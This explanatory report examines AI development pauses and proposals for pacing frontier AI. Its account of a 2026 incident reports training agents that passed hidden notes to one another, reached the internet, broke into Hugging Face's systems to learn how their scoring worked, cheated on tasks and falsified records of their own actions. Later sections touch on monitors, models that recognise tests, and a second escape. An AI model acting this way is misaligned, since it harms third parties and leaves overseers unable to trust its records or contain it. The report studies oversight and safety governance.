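1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure it does not hack into other systems.
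2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

The first layer covers training, so the accord applies earlier than rules that take effect only at release. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

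Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government that by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike out both words. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. Those meetings could matter if the companies used them to discuss joint limits.

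The accord also requires less than the companies had already promised. At Seoul, all of these companies except Nvidia had promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The accord has no thresholds and does not require companies to pause, even while problems are being fixed. The board committee must make sure that problems are fixed, but the accord sets no deadline.

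## What happened when developers did pause?

OpenAI halted some of its training two months before it signed the White House Accord, and Anthropic put off a training run two months after signing. In December, the press reported that US officials had asked both companies to stop one line of research. These halts were short, and it is not certain that the last one happened. Biologists have twice paused risky work for longer, once for seven months and once for just over three years.

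### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In May 2026, while OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release, agents that should have worked alone began leaving notes for one another in shared software, and some found ways onto the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the next incident did not know how much the agents were communicating.

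On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' notes. OpenAI had repaired the damage it could see, and it resumed its tests of hacking ability without understanding what the agents were doing. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages. Within days they were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

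The agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and shared what they found, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July, and a day later it linked its own agents to the attack. Most of the activity on the agents' main message board had ended almost a week earlier, after many of their runs finished. OpenAI's order to stop therefore came too late to protect Hugging Face, although agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems that day.

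Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks within hours. But the agents believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and they carried out the attack mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had not set the program up to make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

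Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task and took part anyway. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all small. Staff rely on these records to decide whether a run is safe to restart.

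METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's planned repairs, so their report does not show whether the company was ready to restart.

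### What stopped, and what it took to restart

OpenAI paused several kinds of work and restarted them at different times. The dates below come from two OpenAI publications, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later.

| Work | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Research in which top models could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident, resuming one task at a time |
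| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Work on the coming model Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, until each task met the rules |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Customer products and other research | Did not stop |

The longest of these halts with a known end lasted only about five and a half weeks, assuming OpenAI held its largest run from the day it discovered its agents' part in the attack. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused part of its development over safety.

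OpenAI attributed the halt to the attack and to evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Altman had said in late July that the incident forced the company to pause training, Axios reported, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 6 August. The attack therefore seems to have started the halt, and the written threshold then extended it. This is some evidence that such thresholds affect what a company does, but not that one would have stopped OpenAI without an attack.

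OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. It required stronger barriers around any task that runs model-written code, and tighter limits on internet access. It also required automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Engineers can check whether these measures are in place, but the last condition, stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training, is harder to check. OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

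It did publish some results for Astra. In a test modelled on the July attack, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement if the test reflects how Astra behaves elsewhere, but models can now often tell when they are being tested.

The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's runs may therefore continue for an hour before anyone stops them, whereas in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a technician stops the run first and justifies the decision within the hour. Both plans put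 the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would not have mattered in that case.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, because a model had escaped its closed test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which gives AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge. This time OpenAI halted all training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The second halt is evidence that the conditions OpenAI had set for restarting after the first were insufficient. It also shows that the company was willing to stop twice in one summer, the second time apparently more broadly.

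### Whether rivals gained on OpenAI

Not all other companies slowed down with OpenAI. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasts OpenAI with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. A day after OpenAI's August announcement, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He added that the AI companies had no such formal agreement.

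There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost ground. Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index after its release, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's best model. But the effect of such short halts would be hard to detect on the index. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, two weeks of progress amount to about half a point, and five and a half weeks to about one and a half. The gap between two companies can change by that much depending on which released a model last.

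The halt also served OpenAI's own interests. The agents had broken into its research systems as well as other companies', so it needed to repair its defences whether or not it cared about anyone else's safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the occasion to call for tools to coordinate such pacing between laboratories and countries. Those tools would be less necessary if companies could expect every halt to set them back as little as this one did.

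### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic paused at an earlier stage, before pretraining had begun. It had planned to start pretraining its next model in November, but on 30 November it announced that it had postponed the start until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

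Anthropic delayed only one pretraining run and continued the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safeguards from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. The transfer may matter more than the delay, because it reduces capability research while the run is on hold and gives the safety teams more people to use the time.

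Anthropic also began its experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capability research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It is too early to tell how well staff can separate capability research from other uses of a model, such as writing code that capability research and other research both need.

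ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It has not published a test for whether that progress is enough. Like OpenAI, it decided by itself to stop and will decide by itself when to restart. It announced the delay only after the original start date had come, so outsiders could not watch the decision being made.

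Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the time post-training them. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they don't know which runs Anthropic had planned or where its chips went instead. Evaluators inside the company could find out if they had access to the original schedule and compute records.

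Anthropic's six-week delay is longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, and it is a large part of the lead that any American company has over the next. A few weeks before Anthropic stopped, METR had estimated from internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic gave up about as much progress in six weeks as it had previously made in three months.

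Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after its stock market listing raised $81 billion. Shareholders may have been responding to other news, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market punishes any company that delays a model for safety. It is weaker evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay, which would affect revenue far more.

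It is too early to see how rivals will respond. Another commenter on the post suggested that Anthropic could wait because Chinese companies had begun to fall behind and OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic paused when the competitive risk was unusually low. That would have been sensible, but the delay would then be weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were catching up.

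### A disputed request to stop cryptography research

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that companies had been telling officials since the summer that their progress was much faster than expected.

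On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

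The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They argued that people should learn of weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

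Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the agency made a formal request, what any request covered, and whether anyone stopped work. The public record shows only that the companies restricted access.

This case differs from the others because the research results were themselves dangerous. When OpenAI paused training, a rival could not copy anything harmful from the pause. But if Anthropic had announced that it was stopping work on encryption because it was close to a breakthrough, it would have told other states where to look, so officials had good reason to ask in private. However, a secret halt does nothing to persuade a rival to stop as well, because nobody can copy or trust a pause they don't know about.

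VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without making it public. If that is right, the known pauses are only part of the total. They may not be typical, because companies announce the pauses that make them look responsible and governments may keep quiet about those that reveal a weakness.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into human gut bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

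In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the recombinant DNA technique and had as much to lose from a pause as anyone. Other recombinant DNA work could continue, though the signatories urged caution with animal genes.

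The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied. Berg later wrote that the moratorium was universally observed, despite some researchers' dismay, and no breach has come to light. Few laboratories could do the work, most of their leaders knew one another, and a few public bodies funded it. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to stop too. The halt also had a foreseeable end, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

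In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They had almost no new evidence about the danger because nobody had done the experiments, so they agreed on how to work safely without it. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, such as sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Most work could resume, but the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into binding rules for the research it funded.

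Later experiments suggested that the biologists had overestimated the danger, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the moratorium was probably a false alarm that did little harm. It delayed a small part of one field by seven months, and it left scientists with precautions they could loosen as they learned more.

The rules came under more strain once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with one at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, which was likely to be worth a great deal of money. The San Francisco group used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. It later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The lapse did no known harm, but it came less than a year after the rules took effect, in a field that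 had kept a voluntary moratorium when less was at stake.

### The pause in risky virus research, 2014–17

The US government itself imposed the second pause in biology, through its control of research money. In 2011, two groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012. It lasted a year because governments needed much longer to decide on rules.

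Then, in the summer of 2014, a series of accidents embarrassed American laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have breathed in live anthrax, and the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. At the NIH, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved experiments like those on the ferrets, but they showed that laboratories make mistakes.

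In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had money, from any source, to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them because it judged that some of the work was needed to prepare for outbreaks. Researchers with private or foreign money did not have to stop.

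It was also hard to decide which work the pause should cover. In 2016, the NIH decided that it did not cover a bat coronavirus project partly carried out in Wuhan. Officials told the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, the NIH accused EcoHealth Alliance, which ran the project, of failing to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. A pause that covers only dangerous work depends on someone judging which work is dangerous, and the people who know most about the work usually want to continue it.

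During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and consulted its biosecurity advisers. In 2016, the advisers concluded that only a small subset of such research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, on the day the government adopted a system for reviewing proposed experiments before funding them. As at Asilomar, the halt ended because officials had agreed on a procedure, not because anyone had shown that the experiments were safe.

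The argument continued despite the procedure. In 2019, the public learned from a journalist that two of the best-known flu projects had got permission to resume. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

### A long halt with a rival close behind

None of these cases involved both a long halt and a competitor that could gain a decisive advantage by continuing, the two conditions that would make a pause in an AGI race hardest.

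| Pause | Length | Did competitors stop too? | What a competitor could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Two to about five and a half weeks for the first halt | No | A few weeks' progress |
| Anthropic, 2026–27 | At least six weeks | No shared pause | A few weeks' progress, perhaps the lead |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Unknown, and the request is disputed | Unknown | Knowledge useful for espionage |
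| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Seven months | Yes, as far as anyone knew | Scientific credit |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Three years and two months | Only those who relied on US funding | Scientific credit |

The long pauses were possible partly because those who fell behind would have lost little. A biologist whose rival published first lost a paper, or at worst a Nobel Prize. No company was founded on recombinant DNA until Genentech in 1976. In an AGI race, a programme's leaders may think their company's survival or their country's security depends on being first.

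The Soviet Union did ignore the spirit of Asilomar. Its biologists attended the meeting, but their government had recently set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, partly with the new genetic techniques. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The moratorium probably gave the Soviet Union little advantage, since it was short and Soviet biology was well behind. But scientists at the time could believe that everyone was observing the pause while a rival state was building a secret weapons programme in the same field.

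The cases show that an AI company can stop a large training run, keep its products going and start again without an obvious loss of position. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt even that. The cases also suggest that a halt is more likely to end well when there are precautions that staff can put in place and check, as there were at OpenAI and Asilomar. But OpenAI first restarted in early July after fixing the wrong problem, and another escape followed its restart in August. A programme that pauses because nobody knows how to align its next model would be in a worse position than OpenAI or the Asilomar biologists, because its staff could not list the repairs needed or estimate how long they would take.

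No AI company has yet stayed paused while a competitor passed it. Both companies chose when to stop, and companies are more likely to stop when they expect to lose little by it, so these pauses probably understate how much a company would lose in a harder pause. Anthropic may provide better evidence in January. If its safety work is behind schedule and OpenAI or Google has just released a stronger model, it will have to choose between extending the delay and starting the run.

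## Can rival companies slow down together?

Each AI company that has paused did so alone, while its rivals were free to carry on. If the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place to the others, and each would find it easier to maintain a pause. They would have to agree on what to limit and let someone check that they complied. They would also need a legal way to make such an agreement, since competition law generally forbids rivals from deciding together how fast to improve their products.

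### The 2023 scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published a detailed plan in September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The letter had asked for a pause of fixed length. Under their plan, developers would pause only when tests found a sufficiently dangerous capability, and would do so every time:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
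2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research. They would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models, because they could not restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download.

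Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tells the others when one company's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. The paper does not settle how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar to the one that failed.

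Both gaps would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on any similar model. They could have argued that their models were not similar, or that OpenAI's inability to rule out the threshold did not count as a failed test.

### How the idea came back

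On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. In a report published the same day, OpenAI took a different position, writing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

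Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, said that a global pause would have seemed "totally non-credible" until recently. He was still sceptical about how one would work for Chinese companies or open-source models, according to The Executive Brief. He suggested that companies might agree to something narrower, such as slowing the release of models to consumers. That would be easier to monitor, but companies could still develop new models at full speed.

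In July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually drew more than 1,200 signatures. Its central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for governments to support international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had said some of its senior leaders signed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

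Later that month, Amodei set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third is coordination with authoritarian states. He warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

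Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, both responded favourably. But endorsing a general plan doesn't commit a chief executive to any particular limit on his own company. When Amodei followed up in November with an outline for legislation that included a speed limit, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

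### Waiting periods

As a self-imposed experiment, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in capability research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

He proposes a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, and a law has to draw a line somewhere between routine help, such as writing code to filter data, and a model that builds its own successor. During the waiting period, staff can keep using older models in research while they examine the new one.

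What a wait costs depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it would let researchers work g times as fast. During a wait of L days, they do work at the old speed that would have taken them L/g days with the new model. Each new model therefore sets them back by

L(1 − 1/g)

days. If every model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 75-day wait costs 25 days per model, and a 14-day wait costs fewer than five. If every model triples the speed, the 75-day wait costs 50 days. So the wait does little while models are modest helpers and slows a company much more as they come close to doing the research themselves. (The formula holds only while new models arrive further apart than the length of the wait.)

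The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a much fuller model. Lifland reports the median delays to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so can fully automate their work, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
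| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The second assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants AI development to slow down far more than this.

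The assumption about increments is the doubtful one. Amodei's rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve its model in ten small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with the previous version.

Anthropic's recent internal models give an idea of how much capability a wait would withhold from researchers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 175.8 for a model from August, 181.8 for one from September and 186.3 for one from November on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If those dates mark when the models were ready, a 60-day wait would have left researchers with the September model at the end of November, and a 90-day wait with the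 August one. The August and November models are 10.5 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the usual rate if a point means roughly the same on both versions of the index.

Delaying a single training run gains much less. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model implies that a six-week delay to one pretraining run, such as Anthropic's, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work Anthropic plans to do in that time, but frontier AI progress would hardly slow if every company agreed to postpone one run.

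### Caps on research compute and conditions on safety

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on research compute, which limits how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

Such a cap on total compute differs from the thresholds for single training runs that many laws use. California and New York define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, appeared alongside the news that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run, even if it put no limit on its own pace. He still calls compute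 perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A cap on total compute would cover all of these uses.

If regulators capped a company's research compute at today's level, the company would still do as much research as it does now, and better methods would let it get more out of each operation. The cap would therefore stop the acceleration that comes from new chips, but research would still progress.

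Governments or companies could instead make the next step depend on safety. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Unlike the other limits, this one has the advantage of tying the pace of development to progress in alignment research, since companies would have to wait only until researchers found a reliable way to align models.

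The drawback is that someone has to judge the safety argument, and Lifland expects people to dispute such judgements. Since nobody can yet write a full safety case for a much more capable model, a strict reviewer would stop everything, while a lenient one would let a company proceed because of a well-written document. Two companies that promised to wait for a good enough argument could both act in good faith and still move at very different speeds.

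### A common limit on loss

OpenAI has proposed a limit based on a number that developers already measure in every training run. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as the model's predictions improve. In this example perplexity is 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

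Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that nearly everything modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They would adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

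Loss is a useful measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one figure and does not saturate as ordinary tests do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agents learned to cheat. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for.

To start the process, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Altman hoped the whole field could agree on limits, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to base them on (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

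In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. A limit of 0.70 would take effect in about two and a half months at the new pace but in almost a year and a half at the old one, so companies that agreed on a limit could not be sure when it would stop them. However, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

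A shared limit on loss also requires companies to measure loss in the same way. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732, but these figures can't be compared directly because each company uses its own text and units. Even on the same text, a company whose tokens are twice as long will report a loss per token about twice as high for equally good predictions. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes most of that difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text for testing every company's models.

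### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but he gave three reasons against basing a limit on it.

**Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds.** Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, yet on Anthropic's capability index they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's models follow the same pattern:

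| Model | Loss on OpenAI's scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed OpenAI to train o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the claim that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made nearly all the progress it made in those years.

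Larsen and colleagues accept the point but think it makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI that fully automates AI research, and that this AI could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. That possibility makes the gap more serious than Kaplan's historical examples do.

**Companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business**, because customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to raise it without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second objective. Some of these changes also have legitimate uses. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a general capability index would have to make its product worse or lie.

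Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they would find it harder to decide whether a company whose models had started to predict several tokens at a time was cheating or using a better method.

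**A limit on pretraining would shift effort to reinforcement learning.** Companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them more heavily through trial and reward, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward the model. A mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue reward for its own sake, and Anthropic has some evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

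He also gives figures for four models that went through post-training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may just have behaved better for the auditors.

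OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people have less to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. A limit on how far loss may fall would restrict hidden reasoning but encourage heavy reinforcement learning. A limit on the finished model's capability would let each company choose its own mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

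Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three are closer to what people fear, but developers can measure the first two only once the model exists, and by then it may be able to recognise that it is being tested.

Each of these limits also leaves an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could later speed up progress. Under a limit on loss, Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep discovering better methods that they are not yet allowed to use. A thief could take those methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. A cap on research compute leaves unused chips that a company could quickly return to capability research, and a waiting period leaves finished models. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss,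 because an overhang does net harm only if the later jump in capability outweighs the time gained. They would also like companies to limit research into pretraining methods.

### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these limits would reassure a rival who had to take the company's word for it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. They would have roughly an employee's access, on a continuing basis. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished results. What they would look for depends on the limit:

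| Limit | What an evaluator would examine | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Logs of which models researchers use | Whether a model is "significantly" more capable; whether a task is capability research |
| Cap on research compute | Records of what the chips were doing | Whether an experiment serves capability or safety |
| Safety condition | The safety case and the tests behind it | Whether the argument is good enough |
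| Limit on loss | The pretrained model's score on a shared text | Whether the company raised the score on purpose |

The judgements in the last column are the reason for having people inside. A log can record when a researcher used a new model, but someone who talks to the researcher and reads the code is far more likely to find out why.

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has a pilot with Apollo Research to work towards the same arrangement, which Apollo announced alongside *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The White House Accord also supports outside evaluation, but it is not binding.

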